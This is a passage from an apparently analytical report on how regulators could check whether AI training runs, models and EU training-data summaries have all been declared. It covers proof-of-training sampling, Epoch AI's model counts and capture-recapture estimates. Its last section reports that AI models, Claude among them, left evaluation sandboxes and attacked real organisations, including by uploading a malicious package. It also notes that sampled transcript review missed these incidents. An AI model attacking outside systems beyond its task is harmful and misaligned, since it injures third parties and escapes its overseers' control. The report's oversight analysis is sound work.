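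Proof of training is the method closest to a completeness audit. Yonadav Shavit proposed a version of it in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights the chip is working on and store a hash, a short code calculated from that snapshot. Inspectors would later choose some chips at random and ask the developer which training run each hash came from. They could check the answer by repeating parts of the run on a computer that both sides trust and comparing the results. A hash that belongs to no declared run would be evidence that the developer omitted a run.

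The inspectors start from the chips, so they don't need to know that a run exists in order to find it. They also don't need to check many chips if the run is large. On Juniper's cluster, an undeclared run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 32% of the chips for the whole quarter. If inspectors chose ten chips at random, their chance of missing the run would be:

(1 − 0.32)^10 ≈ 2%

A smaller or slower run would occupy fewer chips at a time, so inspectors would need a larger sample to detect it. The calculation also assumes that the snapshots are genuine and that the inspectors have a full list of chips. Sampling the declared cluster would not reveal a run on a second cluster that Juniper never declared.

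In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes a simpler check that he also attributes to Shavit. An auditor sends a mathematical challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns whether a chip is in use but not what it is computing. Belfield would combine anonymous reports of chip use with site inspections, and the two should agree. He expected only a few companies to be capable of the largest training runs, and each to carry out one or two a year, so inspectors would have a manageable number of sites.

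In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues set out six largely independent approaches and argue for using several at once. One uses security features in the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. With several in use, a company that can falsify one source still has to make the others agree. But many of the technical devices do not exist yet or haven't had demanding tests. The approaches that depend on people need less new engineering, so regulators have good reason to set up protected reporting channels without waiting for better chips.

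### How nuclear inspectors check declarations

Much of this research borrows from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors, like an auditor of training reports, have to establish whether a declaration is complete as well as correct.

To check whether it is correct, inspectors use a balance much like Juniper's:

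Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The difference is rarely exactly zero because every measurement has some error, so inspectors ask whether it is too large for measurement error to explain. They can also measure plutonium again years later, whereas someone auditing computing time can't remeasure last year's chip-hours and has to rely on records made at the time.

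Physical evidence can also reveal omissions. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single campaign two years earlier. The IAEA's analysis of samples pointed to several campaigns, so the agency had evidence of undeclared activity before it knew how much plutonium North Korea had left out.

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret uranium enrichment programme while the IAEA spent years checking its declared material. In response, the IAEA strengthened its search for undeclared activities. Under the Additional Protocol, which it introduced in 1997, states provide information about more of their nuclear work and give inspectors access to more places. Inspectors now use environmental samples and satellite images as well as material balances.

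AI inspectors would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors in some respects. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that chips aren't radioactive, so border detectors can't pick them up, and that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them. But a national regulator could compel companies in its own territory, whereas the IAEA needs states' consent to inspect. The Defense Production Act, the US law behind the 2024 survey, lets the president order inspections of company records and premises, but the proposed rule included no programme for using that power to look for unreported runs.

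The scope of the IAEA's conclusions depends on how much it has been able to check. For a state with a full safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol, it normally concludes only that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It can conclude this about *all* nuclear material only if the state has both agreements in force and inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Similarly, an AI regulator that had checked 18 reports against developers' records could justify a conclusion about the reported runs. To draw a conclusion about all runs, it would also have to search the clusters, cloud bills and stored weights for unreported ones.

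## Epoch AI's count of large models from public evidence

Outsiders can count large models from what companies announce and sell, without access to developers' clusters or cloud bills. Epoch AI has done this for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold. It identified 33, plus another 22 that it couldn't rule out. The European Commission hasn't published its own list, so this is probably the best public estimate of how many models the European rule should cover.

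### Where Epoch AI looked

Epoch AI searched recent releases from leading developers, top scores on benchmarks and leaderboards, and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models openly. It checked every recent release from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. It checked other developers in its database more briefly. Those briefer checks were important because Anthropic, which isn't among the seven, made five of the 33 models.

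Epoch AI used test scores to find lesser-known developers. Its minimum score was the lowest among three early models above the threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra), and any model that reached it became a candidate. The tests included MMLU and Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between pairs of answers. For Chinese models, Epoch AI checked two Chinese leaderboards and used a lower minimum, based on models trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. It then estimated each candidate's training compute.

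This search could miss a company that made poor use of 2 × 10^25 FLOP and got a model worse than GPT-4, even though the law would still cover it. Epoch AI would notice such a model only if it was already following the company or if many people downloaded the model.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI reviewed the leading services individually. It compared them with Meta's Movie Gen, which took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 produced better video, and both companies had plenty of chips, so Epoch AI listed both models. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing models of this size.

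### The 33 models and the other 22

Epoch AI gives each model one of three confidence labels.

| Label | Models | Examples, with estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| High-precision | 9 | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |
| Low-precision | 14 | GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.6 × 10^25) |
| Speculative | 10 | Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26), Sora (no estimate) |

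Eight of the ten speculative models have no compute estimate. Epoch AI included GPT-4.1, for example, because it performed better than GPT-4.5 and OpenAI had more hardware by the time GPT-4.1 came out.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a page of its database documentation, uses different labels and gives each a 90% confidence interval. A "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one within a factor of about 31. These labels don't correspond exactly to those in the count. GPT-4 is low-precision in the count, but the documentation uses it as an example of a speculative estimate. Even a factor of 10 either way, which is narrower than the speculative interval, would put GPT-4 anywhere from 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, a range that extends well below the threshold.

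Some entries depend on judgement. Inflection said its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which is 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. That figure would leave the model off the list. But Inflection had reported 10^25 FLOP for the older and weaker Inflection-2, so Epoch AI assumed that Inflection-2.5 used at least as much.

Epoch AI believes the other 22 models are below the threshold. For some, the confidence interval extends above 10^25 FLOP. For others, Epoch AI had too little information to make an estimate but thought the model's ranking and its developer's resources made a large training run possible. The 22 include two video models, Kling and Seedance.

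Suppose the AI Office had notifications for 30 models, all among these 55. Coverage would be 91% if only the 33 are over the threshold and 55% if all 55 are.

The total may be more accurate than the list of names. If five of the 33 are below the threshold and five of the 22 are above it, the total of 33 is correct but ten models are in the wrong group. These errors would hardly matter to a researcher studying the growth of the industry, but they would matter to an official using the list to decide which companies to write to.

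### Versions of the same model

Epoch AI counts releases built on the same large model as one model, so all the variants of Llama 3.1 405B are one entry. This is close to the Commission's same-model rule. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) also counts DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as one model because R1 is V3 with further training.

Outsiders can apply the rule only if they know which model the developer started from. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, and it lists o1, o3 and GPT-4o separately. If all three came from one pre-training run, the count of 33 is two too high.

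Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, whereas the Commission adds compute from later training to the total. A count based only on Epoch AI's main compute column could easily omit a model like the invented Cedar 1.5, which crossed the threshold through reinforcement learning.

### A count from June 2025

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* dates the finding of "over 30" models to June 2025. On 24 November 2026, Epoch AI's page still gave the total as 33. That count must be out of date, because it doesn't include Grok 4, which Epoch AI named in September 2026 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

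Developers announced roughly two models of this size per month during 2024. If that pace had continued after June 2025, the total would have reached about 67 by late November 2026. The actual total may well be higher. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the European threshold in the coming months.

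The database behind the count is much more current. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, it held 3,545 models of all sizes on 13 June 2026. Epoch AI runs an automated search every week and aims to add major models within two weeks of release, though less prominent models can take months. Readers can report missing models by email.

Filtering the public database for models above 10^25 FLOP would not update the count of 33, because the filter drops every model without a compute estimate. In the 2025 list, it would have removed Sora, o3 and six others. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* gives the same warning about an earlier dataset. To update the count, someone has to make those judgements again for every large model released since.

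### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

When a developer publishes the number of parameters and training tokens, Epoch AI can use the approximation from the first section. It prefers this to estimates based on hardware, because those usually require a guess about utilization. But many developers publish neither set of figures. For seven of the 33 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, Epoch AI relied mainly on test scores:

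1. Collect scores on several benchmarks, both for the model in question and for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates the known models' scores to their compute. Scores are low for small models, rise as compute increases and level off near the maximum.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the new model's score, and note the compute there.
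4. Take the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

Developers get better performance from the same compute as their methods improve, so Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. Including less efficient older models would have led it to overestimate the size of a 2024 model's training run.

Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models whose compute it knew, fitting the curves to the rest, and estimating the compute of the models it had left out. For the last three rows, it left out the whole Llama 3 family at once.

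| Model left out | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Correct side of 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | Yes |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | No |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

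On average the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. For a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, an average error would put the true figure at either 6.8 × 10^24 or 3.3 × 10^25. An error of 5.0, the top of the interval, would put it at 3 × 10^24 or 7.5 × 10^25. In the test, Qwen2.5 72B had an estimate of exactly 1.5 × 10^25, and its true compute was about half that.

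If errors average a factor of 2.2, are equally likely in both directions, and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 has roughly a one in three chance of being below the 10^25 threshold. An official could reasonably ask the developer about the model, but the estimate would be a poor basis for accusing the developer of failing to notify.

### Reasoning models and newer models

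Reasoning models, such as o1 and o3, work through a problem at length before they answer. This extra computing during use raises their benchmark scores without adding to training compute, so estimates from a curve fitted to ordinary models would be too high. Epoch AI therefore didn't use benchmark scores to estimate training compute for reasoning models and relied on what it knew about their developers' hardware and earlier models. Leading developers now sell mostly reasoning models, so benchmark scores are least useful for the models a regulator cares about most.

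Newer models' scores can also lead to overestimates of their training compute, even when they aren't reasoning models. Epoch AI cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 each year. If a model came out a year after the models used to fit the curve, and its scores suggested 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure would be about 1.1 × 10^25 at the slower rate of progress and 3.8 × 10^24 at the faster one. Epoch AI declined to estimate the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores for this reason, though it still put the model on the list.

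The method could also give wrong results for distilled models, because they can score well after fairly little training of their own. Epoch AI's entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet cites a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that no larger or more expensive model was involved in its training. Outsiders rarely have such a statement to rely on.

### Unreleased models

A model that a developer never announces has no release page, public scores or downloads. Epoch AI's database requires reliable documentation that a model exists, so it can't include such a model. Epoch AI counted Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still in training, but Meta had already announced it.

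Epoch AI thinks the public probably knows about the largest models of any given time. That may be true of models that developers plan to sell, but it is hard to check for other models. People outside OpenAI learned from a newspaper report that GPT-6.1 Astra had been shelved. Final training runs also take up a minority of research compute at other developers, not just OpenAI. A March 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports new evidence of this pattern after the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Some of the remaining compute may have gone to large models that nobody outside the developers has heard of.

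### Two forecasts

In spring 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. These ranges give an idea of how many models regulators may have to count. Kumar and Manning projected how much compute developers would use for training each year and divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. Both forecasts therefore depend on spending continuing to grow and on developers splitting compute between large and small models much as they have before.

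Epoch AI had counted 33 models as of June 2025. From there, developers would reach 103, the bottom of the first range, by announcing about 1.7 models a month, slightly fewer than in 2024. They would need to announce about 6.5 a month to reach 306, the top of the range.

Epoch AI forecast the number of models above 10^26 FLOP. It projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then estimated how many notable models developers would release each year and assigned them sizes below the largest run, based on the pattern from 2010 to 2024. It used three scenarios to show how much the forecast depends on its assumptions.

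| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Epoch AI calls the aggressive scenario plausible but unlikely. It would need about 700 gigawatts of power for training alone, while forecasts for all AI data centres in 2030 centre on about 100 gigawatts. The totals may also be too low, because they include only notable models. When Epoch AI made the forecast, it knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP but considered only 156 of them notable. By 2030, models of 10^26 FLOP could be just as ordinary, so the forecast could leave some of them out.

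Epoch AI tested its approach by using older data to forecast the number of new models in 2024. The forecasts were off by an average of five across four thresholds when it used data up to 2022, and by 8.5 when it used data up to 2019. An error of five is small relative to a total of 235, but large relative to the 10 models that Epoch AI expected above 10^26 by the start of 2026.

That near-term forecast is hard to check because Epoch AI hasn't updated its list. In June 2025, only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP, and the range for Claude Opus 4 started at 5 × 10^25. The median scenario assumed the largest run would grow 4.6-fold each year. Starting from Grok-3 in February 2025, that rate gives a largest run of about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026, ten times the largest Epoch AI knew of by then.

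One explanation is that companies slowed down. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how GPT-4.5's disappointing reception fed doubts about ever-larger pre-training runs, but argues that the race isn't over. Another explanation is that larger runs took place and developers published too little for anyone to estimate their size. Epoch AI had already noticed companies publishing fewer training details. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, but a six-year average could hide a recent slowdown.

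### Estimating how many models two lists have missed

An outside count is more useful when officials can compare it with their own register, even if both are incomplete. Biologists use the same idea to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about half of all the fish.

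Suppose a regulator has notifications for 24 models, researchers have independently listed 20, and 14 models are on both lists. The regulator's register contains 70% of the researchers' models. If it contains 70% of all models, there are about 34. The Chapman formula does this calculation with a correction for small numbers, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists and m is the number of models on both:

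Estimated total = (n1 + 1)(n2 + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

(24 + 1)(20 + 1) ÷ (14 + 1) − 1 = 34

Together, the two lists contain 30 different models, and by the formula's estimate about four more are on neither. The register's coverage would be 24 out of 34, or 71%.

The estimate depends on matching the entries correctly and on the accuracy of the researchers' list. If officials miss four of the 14 matches because the developers filed under code names, the estimate rises to about 47. If three of the researchers' 20 models are below the threshold, and so are rightly missing from the register, the correct estimate is 29.

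A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that being on one list doesn't make a model more likely to be on the other. Famous models are likely to be on both. Suppose 45 models exist, and each list has 90% of the famous ones but only 20% of the obscure ones:

| | Models that exist | On the register | On the researchers' list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16 |
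| Obscure | 25 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 45 | 23 | 23 | 17 |

(23 + 1)(23 + 1) ÷ (17 + 1) − 1 = 31

The lists contain 29 different models, and the formula gives an estimate of two missing from both, but 16 are actually missing. The famous models produce a large overlap, which makes both lists look nearly complete.

Officials could apply the formula to famous and obscure models separately. In this example they would get about 20 famous models and 17 obscure ones, for a total of 37, which is closer to 45 but still too low. The estimate for obscure models also depends on a single match. It would be 35 with no matches and 11 with two.

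The AI Office could try this with its own notifications and Epoch AI's database, but the estimate would probably be too low for the same reason. Epoch AI can easily find a model that tops the leaderboards, and its developer would find it hard to leave unreported. The two lists would overlap even more if officials had already used Epoch AI's database to chase missing notifications. A second list compiled from cloud bills or chip records would depend much less on how well known a model is, and it could include models that their developers had shelved.

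## The search for missing training-data summaries in Europe

The European Commission doesn't publish developers' notifications, but the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model on the EU market. Anyone can look for these summaries and note which models lack one. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, has been doing this since early 2026. By 7 August it had found 39 summaries, as well as 20 models that lacked one but, in its judgment, should have had one. Adding the two figures wouldn't give a reliable coverage rate, because the first counts documents and the second counts models.

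### What developers have to publish

Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training data, even if the model is open-source or was trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this duty began on 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027, the same dates as for notification. The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their rights, for example when a newspaper suspects a developer of training on its articles.

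Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The template covers public and private datasets, user data, synthetic data and pages the provider copied from the web. Providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they copied from, ranked by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies can list fewer.

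Some of the answers could also help with counting models. The provider has to name each version that the summary covers, give the date it went on the EU market and identify any earlier marketed model it is based on. Epoch AI had to guess whether o1, o3 and GPT-4o came from one pre-training run, and a completed template could settle such questions. The provider must also give information about its own unreleased models if they generated synthetic training data, so an accurate summary might reveal a shelved model that outsiders didn't know about. The template is less useful for estimating compute because it gives the amount of training data only in broad ranges, and the top range for text is anything over 10 trillion tokens.

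### How the lab searched

The lab first searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI. According to *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026), it used search engines and AI search tools, then looked through model repositories, compliance pages and technical reports. It found no summaries from any of the six companies. It then used the European Open Source AI Index to look for other developers, and by late January 2026 it had four summaries, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, the Polish project SpeakLeash and Bria AI.

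They also assessed a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, which resembled the template but didn't mention the AI Act duty. Under the template's question about public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

That January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral didn't respond. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an AI Office official in March as saying that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the summaries, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The same month, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI still hadn't published any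 summaries.

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine companies for missing summaries. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives the count from five days later, when the lab had assessed 38 of the 39 summaries. Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reports that by the end of August OpenAI was describing its summaries as part of its compliance with the Act. The latest figures are on the lab's website, *GPAI Training Transparency*.

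| Date | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 | No figure |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | 20 |
| 2 December 2026 | 80 | 46 |

The lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary. It lists a model if it believes the law requires a summary and it couldn't find one, and in August it left out models with the 2027 deadline. *Methodology* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 questions for scoring a summary but doesn't appear to give a rule for deciding which models need one. Anyone trying to reproduce the counts of 20 or 46 would have to decide for themselves which releases were separate models and which had reached the EU market.

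### Why 39 out of 59 isn't a coverage rate

Kauri, another invented company, offers six language models and two image models in the EU. It publishes one summary for all the language models and none for the image models. Under the lab's method, this counts as one summary found and two models missing, so coverage appears to be 33%. But the summary covers six of the eight models, so coverage by model is 75%.

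Published summaries also differ in how many models they cover. The Swiss AI Initiative's first summary covers four models. Google has published single documents for whole families, such as Gemini Pro, while Anthropic and Mistral have published separate summaries for models in the same family. If the 39 documents in August covered an average of two models each, 78 of 98 models (about 80%) would have had a summary.

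The December lists show how much the comparison between companies depends on this choice.

| Developer | Summaries found | Models listed as missing one |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 14 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 |

The table's counts, two documents for Google and 20 for Microsoft, aren't enough to show that Google is doing worse. Google's two documents may cover many models. Microsoft's 20 include summaries for Phi-1 and Phi-2, small models it released in 2023 whose summaries aren't due until August 2027. Phi-2 may not need one. It has 2.7 billion parameters and Microsoft trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, below the Commission's 10^23 guideline for general-purpose models.

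Early summaries like these make coverage look too high, because they count as found while the lab's list of missing summaries omits comparable models that have none. Documents that cover a whole model family make coverage look too low. Correcting for both requires knowing which models each document covers.

The list of models with missing summaries may include some whose summaries aren't due yet, such as Claude Opus 4.1. Claude Opus 4 was already in Epoch AI's June 2025 count, so if Anthropic made 4.1 by training Opus 4 further, the Commission's same-model rule could give Anthropic until August 2027 to publish a summary.

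Between August and December, the number of summaries found doubled, but apparent coverage fell from 66% to 63% because the list of missing summaries grew even faster. Some of the 26 entries added to that list will be new models. Others may have been added because the lab looked at more developers or became stricter about what counts as a separate model, as it had said in August it intended to do.

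### When models can share a summary

Under the Commission's notice, two models or versions can share a summary if their summaries would be identical. The shared summary must name every model it covers. If several models come from the same marketed model but their training data differs, each needs its own summary, which can be limited to the additional data and must link to the original model's summary.

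A provider that trains its own model on more data may also have to update the existing summary. The Commission asks for updates every six months, or sooner if the new data makes a material difference. Because an update doesn't create a new document, a company can comply fully with fewer summaries than releases.

In August the lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol. It suggested that Sol might not need its own summary if Luna was its base model, unless the two differed enough to count as separate models. That seems too generous to OpenAI. If OpenAI used additional data for Sol, Luna's summary would be incomplete for Sol unless OpenAI updated it. Even if the data was identical, the summary should have named Sol so that readers knew it covered both models.

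The lab decided to treat the two as separate in future, partly because it considers both models to have systemic risk. This isn't a strong reason, since the duty to publish a summary applies with or without systemic risk, and whether models can share a summary depends on their training content. In December, Sol's summary was still listed as missing, along with GPT-5.6 Terra's.

The lab's objection to Google is stronger. The lab says Google uses one document for models that differ significantly, including in how Google trained them. If the training data differs, the family document doesn't meet the Commission's condition for sharing, and Google owes more summaries than it has published. But an outsider would need details of the training data to show this, and the summaries are supposed to provide those details. Anthropic's and Mistral's separate documents often show differences within a family.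 Some of these, such as the date a model went on the market, wouldn't rule out a shared summary, because the template allows several dates.

### Summaries that are hard to find or too vague

The lab lists any summary it can't find as missing. It says it found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's summary pages almost by accident. OpenAI's summaries were on a general help page about the AI Act rather than with its model documentation. The Commission expects a provider to publish the summary in a clearly visible place on its official website, and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model.

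No official register collects the summaries. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, an independent dataset built from archived copies, notes that each provider publishes its summaries in its own format. Comparing that dataset with the lab's list could reveal summaries missing from one of them, though both would probably lack the most obscure ones. The lab also asks readers to send in any it has missed.

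A document that is easy to find may still not be the "sufficiently detailed" summary that the law requires. In August the average grade was a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without giving the version, so a publisher couldn't check whether its pages were included.

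By December the lab had graded 64 summaries, and 15 of them had a B or better for transparency. A regulator that counted only good summaries would get a much lower coverage rate. However, a poor grade doesn't prove a breach, because the lab's scoring treats the template's optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that disclose more. The grades also depend very little on how easy a summary is to find, which has a weight of 1 in a system where a question can have a weight of up to 25.

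### Chinese developers

In August the lab found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recent models. It also highlighted Moonshot's Kimi K3 because its abilities were reportedly comparable to those of larger US models.

The December list of summaries included eight from Chinese companies: four from ByteDance, two from MiniMax, and one each from DeepSeek and Tencent. None of the 46 models listed as missing a summary is Chinese. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is on neither list, and neither is any model from Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi or Huawei. The lab may not have established which of these companies' models are on the EU market. If each of these five companies has just one model that needs a summary, the missing list should have at least 51 entries.

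A company with no models on the missing list hasn't necessarily complied, because developers that nobody has checked don't appear on it either. Google has 14 models on the list partly because the lab looked closely at Google.

### The Commission's information requests

The AI Office has its own view of which companies have not published summaries. In late August 2026 it used its new powers to send companies formal requests for information on two subjects. The requests must have gone out by 26 August, when *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that companies in the US, Europe and Asia had been sent them. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, possibly because of a social media post by the Commission's Henna Virkkunen that weekend.

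The Commission sent one set of requests, about safety and security, to selected developers of the most advanced models. Nemko Digital's *EU orders leading AI labs to detail security practices* (2026), which draws on a Euractiv interview with Virkkunen, reports that the Commission asked how developers protect their models from theft by people or by other AI systems. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, whether developers follow the evaluators' recommendations, and how developers monitor use after release. Virkkunen said that some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them.

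The other set concerned copyright and training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries and had not taken part in informal compliance talks with the AI Office. The Commission asked them to provide the summaries and explain how they comply with EU copyright rules.

If Mondaq is right that more than 30 companies had no summaries, the lab's August count of 20 models without summaries was too low, since each company must have at least one such model. The AI Office probably knew of developers that the lab hadn't checked, though it may also have included companies whose summaries it considered too thin. Even the AI Office's figure leaves out any company that lacked a summary but had joined the talks.

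The "more than 30" companies may be the total across both sets of requests. TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, as saying that the requests went to more than 30 companies "in two main areas". If that is the total, fewer companies may have received the request about summaries, and the comparison with the lab's count is weaker.

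Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission didn't name the recipients. Outsiders therefore can't match them against the lab's lists. In December only four companies on the missing list (IBM, Almawave, WRITER and ServiceNow) had no summary at all on the lab's site. Some of the other recipients may have published one since August. DeepSeek, ByteDance and Tencent all have, but outsiders can't tell whether the Commission had written to them.

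The Commission doesn't appear to have published how many companies answered the questions about summaries, or how many admitted that they owed one. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It says the replies were about safety and security, which doesn't fit Mondaq's account of the two sets. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, but about cyberattacks by their models rather than training data.

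## Two counts of evaluation runs, at Anthropic and on Chatbot Arena

Developers have to publish training-data summaries, so outsiders can look for them. But developers keep the records of individual evaluation runs internal, and outsiders normally see only the scores a developer chose to publish. There are two exceptions. In July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records for a particular kind of incident and reported how many runs it had checked. In April 2025, a group of researchers outside Meta worked out how many unreleased models the company had tested on Chatbot Arena.

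### Six problem runs out of 141,006

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), this prompted the company to check whether its Claude models had done anything similar. Anthropic began reading records and stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, had found three incidents by 24 July, and published the results on 30 July.

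The records were transcripts of what a model wrote and did during a run. In all three incidents, the model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into another machine and retrieve hidden information. According to the prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that built the exercises. In six runs, Claude broke into the systems of real organizations.

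| What happened | Model | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| The model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 |
| The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it | Claude Mythos 5 | 1 |
| The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | An internal research model | 1 |

Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, so the rate is easy to calculate:

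141,006 ÷ 6 ≈ 23,500

That is one problem run in 23,500, or one incident in 47,000 if the four runs against the same company count as one.

Neither figure measures the chance that Claude attacks a real organization when it can. Anthropic chose the 141,006 runs because it believed Claude could have obtained internet access in them, but it didn't say how many had a working connection. Claude can't break into outside systems from a sealed environment, so each sealed run in the total lowers the rate. If only 10,000 of the runs had an open connection, the rate among those would be about one in 1,700.

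The six runs also came from only three exercises, with four from the same one. Anthropic didn't publish how many times it ran that exercise. If it ran it 20 times, Claude attacked a real company in a fifth of the attempts, and an average over 141,006 runs of other exercises would hide this.

Anthropic also didn't say which months the runs came from. It has carried out cyber evaluations since February 2025, and the earliest incidents in the July account date from April 2026. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic found no incidents in the preceding 14 months or didn't search all of them.

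Before July, nobody had reviewed most of these transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company monitored some high-risk evaluations but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events, since a random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

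The organizations under attack couldn't supply the missing information. Anthropic reached two of the three before publishing, and neither had noticed anything. The software registry's security systems removed the malicious package but could not detect that it came from an AI evaluation. A regulator that waited for complaints from victims would therefore have counted zero.

### The incident outside the search

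In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from a run that wasn't among the 141,006. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems during a cyber evaluation in January 2026.

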